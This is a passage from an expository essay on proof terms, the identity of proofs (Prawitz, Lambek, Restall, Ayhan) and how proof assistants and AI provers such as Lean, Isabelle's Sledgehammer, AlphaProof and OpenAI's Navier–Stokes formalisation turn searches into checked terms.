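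The proofs also rest on the conjecture that any two types of the same Lean term are definitionally equal, which is the counterpart of uniqueness of types in the simply typed calculus. Carneiro thought he had proved this in his 2019 thesis, but later found an error. The proof sorted derivations into levels and needed substitution to respect those levels, which it does not. He still expects the conjecture to be true. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026), which translates Lean proofs for another checker, needs closely related properties. It notes that these hold without the η-rules, such as the rule that identifies M with λx.M x, and that researchers are still working on the full theory.

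MetaRocq's proofs are more complete but cover less of the language. They omit modules (parameterised collections of definitions), template polymorphism (a way of using one definition at several levels of Rocq's hierarchy of types) and η-conversion. Rocq's standard library needs the last two, so the verified checker cannot yet process it.

MetaRocq's equality test returns either a proof that two expressions are equal or a proof that they are not. To show that the test always stops, MetaRocq assumes normalisation, which means that every well-typed term can be reduced only finitely many times. Rocq cannot prove this about itself, because the proof would imply that Rocq is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out. The other assumption concerns the guard condition, a test which ensures that recursive definitions terminate. MetaRocq takes the guard test as a given function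 with certain properties, but mistakes can occur in guard checking. Rocq Prover's *Release of Rocq 9.1* (2025), for example, includes a fix for incorrect guard checking that had led to inconsistencies. In September 2025, Tabareau and colleagues were working on a verified guard checker and on the theory of η-conversion and definitional proof irrelevance.

For a smaller theory, the assumption about normalisation is unnecessary. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2024) proves in Coq that conversion and type checking are decidable for a version of Martin-Löf's type theory with functions, pairs, natural numbers, equality and one universe. The proof yields an executable checker.

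Both projects verify programs other than the kernels people normally use. Carneiro argues that his results still provide evidence about the C++ kernel. He notes that Lean4Lean performs the same operations in the same order, and that most peculiarities he found in one were also in the other. Trying to prove theorems about checkers has also exposed errors in the official kernels, including a soundness bug in Lean. Sozeau and colleagues found a source of incompleteness in Coq's checker, which the developers fixed in version 8.14.

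A soundness proof for a checker shows that it accepts only what its typing rules allow, but doesn't show that those rules are consistent. For Lean, Carneiro's thesis gave a separate argument for consistency, based on set theory with additional axioms about very large sets. The mistake in the proof about types does not affect that argument, but Lean 4 has since added features that the argument does not directly cover.

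### Theorems that only rules can produce

HOL Light and Isabelle use a different design, called LCF after a proof assistant that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in Edinburgh in the 1970s. An earlier version of the program, at Stanford, had stored whole proofs and tended to run out of memory. Milner's solution was to write the new system in a programming language, ML, with a special type, thm, for theorems. A small kernel contains one function for each basic inference rule. A user can write any program to search for a proof, but ML's type checker ensures that the program can create a value of type thm only by calling the kernel's functions.

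In HOL Light, one can prove the student's theorem in three lines:

```
let th1 = ASSUME `a:bool`           a ⊢ a
let th2 = DISCH `b:bool` th1        a ⊢ b → a
let th3 = DISCH `a:bool` th2        ⊢ a → b → a
```

The right-hand column shows the theorem that each line produces. ASSUME introduces an assumption and DISCH discharges one. DISCH is a program that calls several of HOL Light's basic rules, so the computer performs more inferences than the three lines show. The value th3 contains only the finished theorem, which has no assumptions. It has no record of th1 or th2, and ML can free their memory once the program no longer needs them.

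Arithmetic works in the same way. To prove 2 + 2 = 4, HOL Light runs a program that calculates with binary digits and justifies each step by the system's inference rules. It then keeps the statement it has proved. Lean keeps the proof term refl 4, which it accepts after a computation that may use built-in arithmetic.

A theorem value in a correct LCF system therefore shows slightly more than acceptance does in Lean, because a user's program has carried out the inferences. But someone who receives only the theorem value has less to examine than someone who receives a Lean term. Seeing the inferences would require rerunning the program and logging its calls to the kernel.

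Isabelle can record proofs as proof terms, a feature Stefan Berghofer and Tobias Nipkow added around 2000. When recording is on, each inference rule builds part of the term as it runs, following the Curry-Howard correspondence for implication. A separate checker can then examine the recorded proof without rerunning the program that found it. Full recording uses a lot of memory, and most users leave it off. Berghofer and Nipkow also devised a compact form that omits types and propositions that a program can reconstruct.

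## When two derivations are the same proof

A proof term can leave out types, unused assumptions, lemmas, the order of steps and whole computations. Whether this is a loss depends on what we count as the proof. The expressions 0.5 and 1/2 denote the same number, and which one an author wrote is not part of that number. If two derivations are likewise two notations for the same proof, a term that merges them leaves out no part of the proof.

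### Prawitz's conjecture

In the early 1970s the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz proposed that two derivations represent the same proof exactly when they are equal up to normalisation, meaning that the steps that simplify a derivation, taken forwards or backwards, can turn one into the other. He credited the idea to Martin-Löf. Došen, in *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality* (2003), calls this the Normalization Conjecture and compares it to Church's thesis, which equates the intuitive idea of a computable function with a precise definition. We can't expect a formal proof of either, because each involves an intuitive notion.

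For terms, equality up to normalisation is beta equality, or beta-eta equality if we also identify M with λx.M x. The detour (λx:a.λy:b.x) p and its normal form λy:b.p therefore count as one proof. So do all of Wells's derivations of x:t ⊢ x : t, however many cuts they contain. The infinitely many derivations that share the term (λx.y)(λz.z) also count as one proof, since each reduces to y. For sequent derivations in the logic of implication, the rearrangements that Murfet and Troiani list generate the same relation. If Prawitz is right, terms record too much rather than too little, because they still distinguish a detour from its normal form.

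One of the conjecture's two claims is that equal derivations always represent the same proof. Prawitz thought this fairly unproblematic, but Solomon Feferman disagreed. Suppose one proof establishes ∀x.A(x) and then applies it to a particular object t, while another proves A(t) directly by the same argument. The two are equal up to normalisation, but Feferman held that the first contains more information. Prawitz replied that he regarded a proof as the result of applying certain operations, not as a collection of sentences. Došen sides with Prawitz and thinks Feferman's objection concerns what is provable rather than proofs. The objection still matters for learning about an author's reasoning, because whoever wrote the direct proof may never have noticed that the argument works for every x.

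The other claim is that unequal derivations represent different proofs. Prawitz found this harder to support, and the best argument for it starts from an example.

### Infinitely many proofs of one proposition

Nobody would call (a → a) → a → a a deep theorem, but it has infinitely many normal proofs:

```
0    λf.λx.x
1    λf.λx.f x
2    λf.λx.f (f x)
3    λf.λx.f (f (f x))
```

These are the Church numerals. The numeral n is the function that takes f and returns f iterated n times (Girard, Taylor and Lafont, *Proofs and Types*, 1989).

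There are no other proofs, up to beta-eta equality, when a is a basic type. Every proof has a normal form λf.λx.N, where N has type a. Since a is not an arrow type, N cannot begin with a λ, so it is a variable applied to zero or more arguments. The only variables are f and x, so N is either x or f N′, where N′ is a shorter normal term of type a. Repeating the argument leads to x after finitely many steps. Taylor, who takes the two inputs in the opposite order, describes each proof by the number of times it uses modus ponens.

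The numerals are also all different. If a is Nat, f is the successor function and x is 0, the numeral n returns the number n. (If a is a proposition in Lean, proof irrelevance makes them all equal.)

Under beta equality alone there is one more proof, λf.f, which the eta rule identifies with the numeral 1. Logicians disagree about whether eta preserves the identity of a proof. According to Ayhan, Martin-Löf thinks it doesn't, while Prawitz thought it unlikely that any interesting property of proofs depends on the difference between eta-equal proofs.

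Now suppose somebody wants to merge more proofs than Prawitz does, and proposes that the numerals 2 and 3 are the same proof for every a. Let P and Q be any two proofs of any proposition X. We take a to be X ∧ X ∧ X ∧ X, so that a proof of a is a list of four proofs of X, and let f move each entry one place to the left and repeat the last:

```
start        P, P, P, Q
f once       P, P, Q, Q
f twice      P, Q, Q, Q
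f 3 times    Q, Q, Q, Q
```

The first entry is P after two steps and Q after three. If 2 and 3 are the same proof, then P and Q are also the same proof, so every proposition has at most one proof.

Adding any other equation for implication and "and" would cause the same collapse. Došen calls this property maximality, and credits Henk Barendregt with the idea of using it to defend the conjecture. If equal derivations represent the same proof, and some proposition has two different proofs, then beta-eta equality already equates any two derivations that represent the same proof. The defence covers only these two connectives. When Došen wrote, nobody knew whether maximality held for all of intuitionistic propositional logic.

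### Generality

The mathematician Joachim Lambek suggested a different criterion at about the same time. We generalise a derivation by replacing its propositional letters with different ones wherever the rules allow. Two derivations have the same generality if their most general versions have the same assumptions and conclusion, apart from the names of the letters. Under what Došen calls the Generality Conjecture, two derivations represent the same proof if and only if they have the same generality.

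There are two obvious ways to prove p from p ∧ p, by taking the first component or the second. The first generalises to a proof of p from p ∧ q and the second to a proof of q from p ∧ q, so they have different generality. They also have different normal forms, fst x and snd x, so Prawitz's criterion agrees. The two criteria agree throughout the logic that has only "and", but not once we add implication. Došen's counterexample is the equation

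```
(λx.⟨x,x⟩)(λy.y)   =   ⟨λy.y, λz.z⟩
```

Both sides prove (p → p) ∧ (p → p), and the left side reduces to the right in one step. The right side generalises to a proof of (p → p) ∧ (q → q), but the left side doesn't, because both components come from the same x. The left side is like proving p → p once as a lemma and citing it twice, while the right side proves it twice. The two derivations are the same proof by Prawitz's criterion but different proofs by Lambek's. Došen finds it odd to call two derivations the same proof when one can be generalised in a way the other can't, and he takes the example as a reason to doubt the claim that Prawitz found unproblematic.

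The Church numerals produce the opposite disagreement. If we work out their most general types, we get

| Numeral | Most general version of (a → a) → a → a |
|---|---|
| 0 | (a → b) → c → c |
| 1 | (a → b) → a → b |
| 2, 3, 4, … | (a → a) → a → a |

From 2 onwards, f has to accept its own output, which forces all the letters to be the same. Under the generality criterion, infinitely many proofs that compute different functions therefore count as the same proof. The criterion avoids the collapse from the last section only because the argument for that collapse relies on beta-reduction, which doesn't always preserve generality. Anyone who cares about proofs as programs has a strong reason to prefer Prawitz's criterion here.

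Lambek's generality criterion has the advantage in classical logic. Baaz and Hetzl's discussion of classical cuts began with a derivation that combines two unrelated proofs, P and Q, and reduces to either. If reduction preserves the identity of a proof, P and Q are both the same proof as the combined derivation, and so the same as each other. Every classical theorem would then have only one proof. Under Lambek's criterion, the combined derivation is generally a different proof from both P and Q.

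Either criterion is hard to apply to real mathematics. Došen remarks that it could seem hopeless to decide by these criteria whether two proofs of Pythagoras's theorem are identical, although he blames the size of formal proofs rather than the criteria. Pistone (2021), in *A New Conjecture about Identity of Proofs*, adds that there may be no algorithm for deciding whether two derivations denote the same proof. The difficulties are worst for systems with arithmetic or quantification over propositions.

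### Moving a step past a disjunction

So far the terms have contained only implication and "and". For "or", we write inl M for the proof of A ∨ B that comes from a proof M of A, and inr N for the one that comes from a proof N of B. To use a proof r of A ∨ B, we argue by cases:

```
case r {x.s | y.t}
```

Here s proves a statement C from the assumption x:A, and t proves C from y:B. If r is inl M, the expression reduces to s[x := M].

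Let the context be r:a ∨ b, f:a → c, g:b → c, and consider two proofs of c:

```
fst (case r {x.⟨f x, λz.z⟩ | y.⟨g y, λz.z⟩})
case r {x.f x | y.g y}
```

In the first, the author proves c in each case together with e → e, where e is unrelated to everything else, and then keeps only c. This is plainly a detour, but no beta or eta step removes it, because the case expression stands between fst and the pairs. To deal with such detours, Prawitz introduced permutative conversions, also called commuting conversions, which move a later step into the cases:

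```
fst (case r {x.s | y.t})   becomes   case r {x.fst s | y.fst t}
```

After this, ordinary reduction turns the first proof into the second.

The two sides of a permutative conversion describe slightly different arguments. On the left, an author splits the problem into two cases, reaches the same result in both, and continues from that result. On the right, the author carries out the remaining steps within each case. Ayhan reports that even Prawitz admitted some doubt about whether these conversions preserve the identity of a proof. Girard accepted them for technical reasons, but wrote that they force us to identify "a priori different deductions".

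He also disliked them as mathematics. Ferreira and Ferreira, in *Commuting conversions vs. the standard conversions of the “good” connectives*, quote his remark that one would like to modify natural deduction to correct "such atrocities". They translate intuitionistic logic into a system with quantification over propositions that doesn't need these conversions, and show that the two sides of a commuting conversion become equivalent derivations there. *A new introduction rule for disjunction* (2025) instead adds a third way to introduce a disjunction. This helps to reduce these detours, but the paper leaves open whether the reduction always terminates.

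There is also a direct argument for identifying the two sides. The eta rule for functions lets us rewrite any M as λx.M x, and a general form of the corresponding rule for "or" lets us split any proof that mentions r into cases at the outset. Let M be fst (case r {x.s | y.t}), where r is a variable that doesn't occur in s or t. Splitting gives

```
case r {x.fst (case (inl x) {x.s | y.t}) | y.fst (case (inr y) {x.s | y.t})}
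```

The branch that each inner case takes is now known, so the whole term reduces to case r {x.fst s | y.fst t}. Ayhan attributes this observation to Sam Lindley and Luca Tranchini. Accepting the general expansion rule therefore means accepting the permutative conversion too, and anyone who rejects eta for functions has little reason to accept either.

Pistone defends the same conclusion without starting from eta. Arguing by cases is a schematic rule, which works the same way for every conclusion C. It should therefore make no difference whether we take a further step from C to D after the rule or inside each case. Mathematicians call this kind of uniformity naturality, and Pistone proposes it as a third criterion for the identity of proofs. It also accounts for permutations in the sequent calculus.

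Greg Restall's *Proof Terms for Classical Derivations* (2017) goes further by assigning each derivation in a classical sequent calculus a term that encodes how its premises and conclusions are connected. Two derivations have the same term exactly when permutations of steps, from a class he considers natural, turn one into the other. In the post *A New Paper*, Restall announced that derivations represent the same proof if and only if they have the same term. According to Ayhan, his reason for treating the two sides of a permutative conversion as the same proof is philosophical, namely that information flows from the premises to the conclusion in essentially the same way in both.

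Taken literally, Restall's criterion is stricter than Prawitz's about cuts. Eliminating a cut simplifies the term, and if the simplified term is different, so is the proof. This avoids the classical collapse, because a derivation no longer has to remain the same proof when it is reduced. Restall's terms also have unique normal forms, unlike derivations in Gentzen's classical calculus. The criterion should suit mathematicians who object to treating a proof that uses a lemma as the same proof after the lemma is eliminated.

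### Sense and denotation

Ayhan's proposal accommodates both views. It borrows Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's denotation, which is the thing it refers to, and its sense, which is the way it presents that thing. In his example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" denote the same planet but differ in sense. Girard and colleagues illustrate the distinction with 27 × 37 and 999, which have the same denotation, although it takes a calculation to find this out.

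For a derivation, Ayhan defines the two notions as follows:

- The denotation is the proof to which the end-term refers, where the end-term is the term on the last line. Derivations have the same denotation if their end-terms are equal up to beta-eta equality and the renaming of bound variables.
- The sense is the set of all terms that occur in the derivation. Consistently renaming variables doesn't change it.

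Take the context x:p. The variable rule proves p at once, with the term x. We can also prove p → p first and apply it to x, which gives (λy.y) x. This reduces to x, so the two derivations have the same denotation. Their senses are different:

```
{x}
{x, y, λy.y, (λy.y) x}
```

In the sequent calculus the senses can differ even if the end-terms are identical. An earlier section gave two derivations of a ∧ c from x:a ∧ b and u:c ∧ d, which took the assumptions apart in different orders and ended with the same term. Their senses are

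```
{x, u, y, v, ⟨y,v⟩, ⟨fst x,v⟩, ⟨fst x,fst u⟩}
{x, u, y, v, ⟨y,v⟩, ⟨y,fst u⟩, ⟨fst x,fst u⟩}
```

The sixth entry shows which assumption the author took apart first.

Ayhan leaves open whether permutative conversions preserve a derivation's denotation, though she sees substantial reasons to think they do. She doesn't need to settle this, because the sense changes either way. She also argues that a reader's attitude to a proof depends on its sense. A rational person may accept one derivation and doubt another with the same denotation, because they can follow the steps of only the first.

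The sense is more detailed than the denotation but still omits some of what earlier sections discussed. The two derivations of λx:a.λy:b.x that added the assumption z:c at different points contain the same terms, so they have the same sense. Wells's derivation with two pointless cuts can have the same sense as one with a thousand, because the sense is a set and sets don't record repetitions. Ayhan considered using multisets, which do, but thought an extra occurrence of a variable made no substantial difference to an inference.

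The style of proof affects how much of a derivation's sense a checker receives. In natural deduction, each rule builds its term from the terms in the premises, without substitution. Apart from unused assumptions, the sense therefore consists of the end-term and its parts, which anyone with the end-term can list. In the sequent calculus, substitution can erase intermediate terms such as ⟨fst x,v⟩, so the end-term does not determine the sense.

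### Proofs as objects and proofs as acts

Even a derivation's sense describes the derivation, not what anyone did. Martin-Löf and the philosopher Göran Sundholm distinguish two meanings of "proof". A proof can be an object, a mathematical construction that makes a proposition true and has no author or date. In the judgement M : A, the term M stands for such an object. A proof can also be an act in which somebody comes to know, at a certain time, that a judgement holds.

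The Goldbach example from the previous section shows how far having a proof term can be from knowing that the theorem is true. If the conjecture is provable, anyone can write down a correct term for it in extensional type theory within seconds, without any number theory. The writer may still have no idea whether the conjecture is true, because finding out would require the missing proof. The gap is smaller in Lean, but to know that refl 4 proves 2 + 2 = 4, somebody still has to do the addition or trust a machine that has done it.

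All the criteria in this section concern objects or their descriptions. We can use them to decide whether two submissions contain the same proof, but not whether two authors did the same thing. Suppose three students submit λx:a.λy:b.x for a → b → a. The first worked it out, the second copied it from her, and the third wrote a program that tried every short term until the checker accepted one. The three terms have the same denotation and the same sense, and Restall would not distinguish them either.

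Only the first student came to know the theorem by following the argument. The other two also have good reason to believe it, but their reason is that the checker accepted the term. Either of them could still read the term, go through its two abstractions and see why it works, but the accepted term doesn't show whether they have. Their teacher could find out more by asking each of them to change the term into a proof of a → b → b.

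## How automated provers turn a search into a term

The third student's program, which tried every short term until the checker accepted one, is a crude automated prover. Modern provers choose their attempts far more cleverly but still submit only the one that worked. Following one small theorem from the first idea to the kernel's check shows what happens to the other attempts.

### From a plan to a term

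The theorem is (a → b) → (b → c) → a → c, and the informal plan fits in a sentence: from a we get b, and from b we get c. Lean users rarely type a proof term themselves. They write a script of tactics, which are commands that replace the current goal by goals that should be easier to prove:

```
theorem chain (a b c : Prop) : (a → b) → (b → c) → a → c := by
  intro f g x
  apply g
  apply f
  exact x
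```

Lean turns the script into a term by filling holes. It starts with a single hole, ?1, for the whole proof. Each tactic fills one hole with a piece of a term, which may contain a new hole:

```
tactic          what Lean fills in         what remains to prove
intro f g x     ?1 := fun f g x => ?2      ?2 : c
apply g         ?2 := g ?3                 ?3 : b
apply f         ?3 := f ?4                 ?4 : a
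exact x         ?4 := x                    nothing
```

Lean then puts the pieces together and adds the types:

```
fun (f : a → b) (g : b → c) (x : a) => g (f x)
```

This translation is the elaborator's job. The kernel receives the term and the statement, and checks one against the other without seeing the tactics.

Now suppose a program is searching for the script. After `intro f g x`, it might try `apply f`. Lean reports an error, because f proves b and the goal is c, and the program returns to the previous state. It might also try `exfalso`, which replaces the goal with a contradiction. Lean accepts this step, since anything follows from a contradiction, but f, g and x don't contradict each other. The program could spend hours on this branch before abandoning it. It then discards the partial term, and neither mistake appears in the final term.

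| Stage | What the next stage receives | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| informal plan | the ideas that made it into a script | motivation, rejected plans |
| search | one script that works | failed branches, the scores that guided the search |
| elaboration | a term with its types filled in | the tactics, their order, the intermediate goals |
| kernel check | the verdict | the computations behind it |

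The script itself usually survives in the source file, so a reader often has more to go on than the kernel did. Here is another script for the same theorem:

```
  intro f g x
  haveI y := f x
  exact g y
```

The earlier script works backwards from c, while this one works forwards from a and proves b on the way. Both scripts produce the term above because `haveI` substitutes the proof of b immediately. A script can also contain a failed attempt and still produce the same term. For example, the line `first | exact f x | exact g (f x)` makes Lean try f x and, when that fails, use g (f x).

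### Terms that nobody would write

The tactics discussed so far each contribute a recognisable piece of the term, but others run their own search. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, which describes a prover from 2022, contains an example. The task is to prove x − p = 2 − 2p, given x < 2 and |x − 2| = p. The model's script first states that |x − 2| = −(x − 2), which gives p = −(x − 2), and then calls the tactic `linarith`.

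A person would finish by writing x = 2 − p and subtracting p from both sides. The `linarith` tactic looks for a contradiction instead, and because the goal is an equation, it needs two:

Suppose x − p < 2 − 2p. Then x + p − 2 < 0. But p = −(x − 2) gives x + p − 2 = 0. Subtracting this equation from the inequality gives 0 < 0, a contradiction.

Suppose x − p > 2 − 2p.      The same argument gives 0 > 0.
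```

The tactic searches for numbers to multiply the hypotheses by so that all the variables cancel. The term contains the successful multipliers and a long justification of the algebra, but not the search. It also contains the equation |x − 2| = −(x − 2), because the model stated it with `have`. OpenAI singled out this equation as something the prover had to invent.

Newer tactics such as `grind`, which arrived in Lean 4.22, take this further. Lean's developers describe `grind` as a virtual whiteboard. It records facts, merges expressions it has found to be equal, and lets several specialised solvers add more. The user may type only the word `grind`, but the result is still an ordinary proof term that the kernel can check.

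### Sledgehammer's second search

Isabelle's Sledgehammer, which Lawrence Paulson and his colleagues developed in the 2000s, discards even more. It can throw away a complete and correct proof.

A user who is stuck on a goal calls Sledgehammer, which picks several hundred facts from the library that look relevant. It translates them and the goal into a simpler logic and sends them to external provers such as E, SPASS and Vampire. These typically assume that the goal is false and derive a contradiction. If E succeeds, it may return a hundred steps in the simpler logic. Sledgehammer often takes only one thing from them, the list of facts that E used, and suggests a line like this:

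```
by (metis fact_12 fact_85 fact_310)
```

Metis, a smaller prover inside Isabelle, searches for a new proof from the listed facts. It is much weaker than E, but it can often succeed because it has only three facts to work with instead of several hundred. Every inference it makes goes through Isabelle's kernel, so the correctness of the accepted proof doesn't depend on E or the translation. If either has a bug, Metis may fail to find a proof, but any proof it does find will still be correct. That proof may combine the three facts quite differently from E's.

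In 2010 Sascha Böhme and Tobias Nipkow tested Sledgehammer on 1,240 goals from seven Isabelle theories. E, SPASS and Vampire together found proofs for 48% of them, though that figure is now out of date. Isabelle could not always rebuild the proofs they found, because Metis sometimes ran out of time. One remedy is to keep more of the external proof. Hans-Jörg Schurr, Mathias Fleury and Martin Desharnais wrote a method that replays the proofs of another prover, veriT, step by step, and reported in 2021 that it halved Sledgehammer's failure rate. Sledgehammer can also turn an external proof into a structured text with intermediate claims, which a person may be able to follow.

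### Many attempts for one proof

AI provers use a language model to guide the search. According to the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, every current system works in roughly the same way. The model proposes a tactic or a whole proof, the proof assistant runs it and returns a new goal or an error message, and a search procedure uses that result to decide what to try next. The results can also be used to train the model. OpenAI's 2022 prover already added each proof it found to its training data, then moved on to harder statements.

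The systems differ in how they use informal reasoning. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches over Lean tactics. It trained on about a million informal problems that a model had translated into Lean, and practised on variants of each contest problem before solving it. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Harmonic's Aristotle drafts an informal proof, splits it into lemmas and searches for a Lean proof of each. ByteDance's Seed-Prover proves lemmas separately and collects them for later use. In its most compute-intensive mode, it proposes thousands of conjectures about a problem, most of which never become part of the solution. Seed-Prover proved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems in Lean. By January 2026, Aleph-Prover had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American university competition.

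Researchers often report results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, for instance, solved 82.4% of the school and olympiad problems in the miniF2F benchmark with 32 attempts each and 88.9% with 8,192. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then the chance of at least one success is

```
1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
```

A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one correct proof in 8,192 attempts. That proof may be identical to one from a model that succeeds on its first attempt. The kernel's check is equally reliable in both cases, but it is poor evidence of how well the model understands the problem.

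A search can produce far more text than the proof it finds, as in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 the company announced a proof that the velocity in a solution of these equations can become infinite in finite time. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that about 10,000 AI agents worked in parallel for 88 hours, sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced 130 billion tokens of text. The manuscript has 166 pages, so the agents produced nearly 800 million tokens per page. Formalising and verifying the proof took another 17 hours.

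### Does the Lean proof follow the written one?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* why a formalisation need not check the written argument, though people tend to regard it as a check because it often comes afterwards. Suppose we give a model a correct Lean statement and a written proof, and ask it to revise its Lean code until Lean accepts it. The loop stops when the code proves the statement, and no step compares the code with the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the model can only succeed by departing from it.

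They tried this with GPT-6 Astra on the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The written proof they supplied used the factorisation

```
p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²
```

This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a Lean proof that compiled. In another test, the written proof was correct. It showed that the trace of A² is nonnegative for a real symmetric matrix A by first changing to a basis in which A is diagonal. The model's Lean proof left out the change of basis and used the symmetry of A directly. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted both formalisations could not tell which written proof was sound.

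Bastounis and colleagues then compared parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript with its Lean code. One lemma concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction and F is a smooth function on a two-dimensional torus. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of φ in terms of derivatives of F. In the manuscript, m + 4 derivatives of F are enough, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5.

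The difference comes from the proofs. Both split the functions into waves with frequencies k. Solving for φ can multiply a wave by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by another |k|ᵐ. Each derivative of F that we control gains a factor of 1/|k|. The exponents of |k| therefore add up as follows:

```
manuscript     m + 1 − (m + 4)  =  −3
Lean           m + 1 − (m + 5)  =  −4
```

In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite as long as the exponent is below −2, so either argument gives a bound. The Lean proof uses the weaker estimate, which confirms that the final theorem can be proved without the manuscript's sharper one. Lean has not confirmed the sharper estimate itself.

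Another, deeper mismatch concerns an integral involving the pressure. The manuscript bounds it by citing a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof doesn't use that theorem. It splits the integral differently and relies on an easier fact about the same operators, which introduces an extra term that depends on the gradient of the velocity. The resulting bound is different and doesn't imply the manuscript's. Such a detour can save a prover work, since a written proof can cite a paper but a Lean proof needs the cited theorem in its library or has to prove it.

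Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The comparison covers only two passages in detail, and GPT-6 Astra helped to describe the discrepancies. It does show that the formalisation doesn't guarantee the text. The formalisation can still support the text, since a Lean proof that follows most of a manuscript lemma by lemma is good evidence for those lemmas.

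They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That result applies to a method that would work for every possible text. People can still compare one manuscript with one Lean file, though slowly, as their paper demonstrates.

### Keeping the structure of an argument

*ProofFlow* (2025) tries to make a prover follow the steps of a written proof by controlling which facts are available at each step. It first draws a graph of the proof, with an arrow from each step to the steps that use it. It then states each step as a separate lemma whose only hypotheses are the facts the graph allows.

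Take a short proof that the square of an even number n is divisible by 4:

```
L1    n = 2k for some k       from the assumption that n is even
L2    n² = 4k²                from L1
L3    4 divides n²            from L2
```

If the original assumption and all earlier steps are available when the prover reaches L3, it may apply a library lemma about squares of even numbers directly to the original assumption. This proves L3 without using L1 or L2, which ProofFlow calls a shortcut. ProofFlow prevents this by stating L3 as a lemma whose only hypothesis is n² = 4k², so the prover has to use it. The method is less strict when a step follows from fewer facts than its author used, because the prover can still ignore a hypothesis it doesn't need.

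To test the method, the researchers annotated 184 undergraduate-level problems with step-by-step solutions and dependency graphs. Their score, out of a maximum of 1, combines whether the code compiles, whether each step keeps its meaning and whether the structure matches. ProofFlow scored 0.545, compared with 0.123 for formalising the whole proof at once and 0.072 for formalising it step by step with all earlier steps available. The score rewards the structure that ProofFlow enforces, so the ranking is unsurprising, and a score of 0.545 still allows many mismatches.

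Work from 2026 mostly helps people compare the two versions. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links each hypothesis of a Lean theorem to the assumption in the paper that it formalises, and marks hypotheses that the paper left implicit. An author can then review the assumptions without reading Lean proofs. For a paper on optimal transport, the system proved all twelve results as printed. For one on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 and refuted two that could not be repaired. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, which separates whether a theorem has a complete Lean proof from whether its statement matches the paper's. Progress reports tend to merge these questions. A program can determine whether a proof is complete by following the dependencies and looking for gaps, but deciding whether the statements match requires judgement.

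Some authors compare the text with the Lean code themselves. AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026). Its repository lists the Lean declarations for every numbered statement and proof step, and notes differences such as explicit constants in Lean where the text has O-notation. Lean doesn't check this list, but a reader can use it to compare a single step with the corresponding Lean code.

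### Shortening a proof afterwards

Machine-written proofs can be very long. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude completed Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days and produced some fourteen million lines of Lean. By comparison, all of Mathlib had well over two million lines in July 2026.

In *ProofOptimizer*, Alex Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to shorten such proofs. They had no human examples, so they had the model generate shorter versions and used Lean to check that these still proved the theorem. Once trained, the model is run repeatedly on its own output. It cut the length of machine-written proofs by 87% on miniF2F, 57% on PutnamBench and 49% on Seed-Prover's solutions to the 2025 Olympiad. The shorter proofs also tend to run faster in Lean and make better training data.

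These figures measure the script, not the term. Replacing a page of algebra with a call to `linarith` makes the script much shorter but may make the term longer. Removing dead ends, such as unused claims, makes the argument clearer, but often also removes the last visible trace of the search. A shorter proof may even rest on a completely different idea, since Lean checks only that it proves the same theorem.

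Human preferences about formal proofs are a separate matter from the proofs' length and fidelity. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of nine Lean repositories.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of them, unlike the Navier–Stokes proof.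 About 42% of the main results had Lean formalisations.

When Lean accepts a proof term, the term proves the proposition that Lean elaborated, relative to the definitions and axioms in use. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes this as an unusually definite fact. People still have to decide whether that proposition is the theorem in the manuscript, and in one case the two differ slightly. According to *LeanReviewBench* (2026), the HyperbolicObstruction manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles), while the Lean version omits this requirement. OpenAI's own documentation also states this difference.

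The effect of such an omission depends on where the condition appears. Dropping "two-dimensional" from a theorem about every two-dimensional complex makes the theorem stronger, but dropping it from a theorem that a two-dimensional complex with some property exists makes the theorem weaker, because a complex of any dimension would then be enough.

Checking the statements takes much less work than reading the proofs. LeanReviewBench mentions a project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on 227 items, of which a tool selected 14 for people to check. But even checking the statements has barely begun for OpenAI's collection. *MechAlign* (2026) reports a preliminary review of 201 theorems from 173 projects in the collection. The review compared the formal statements with the comments in the Lean files. Nobody had independently checked those comments against the manuscripts, so any discrepancy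 between a formal statement and a manuscript is still unconfirmed.

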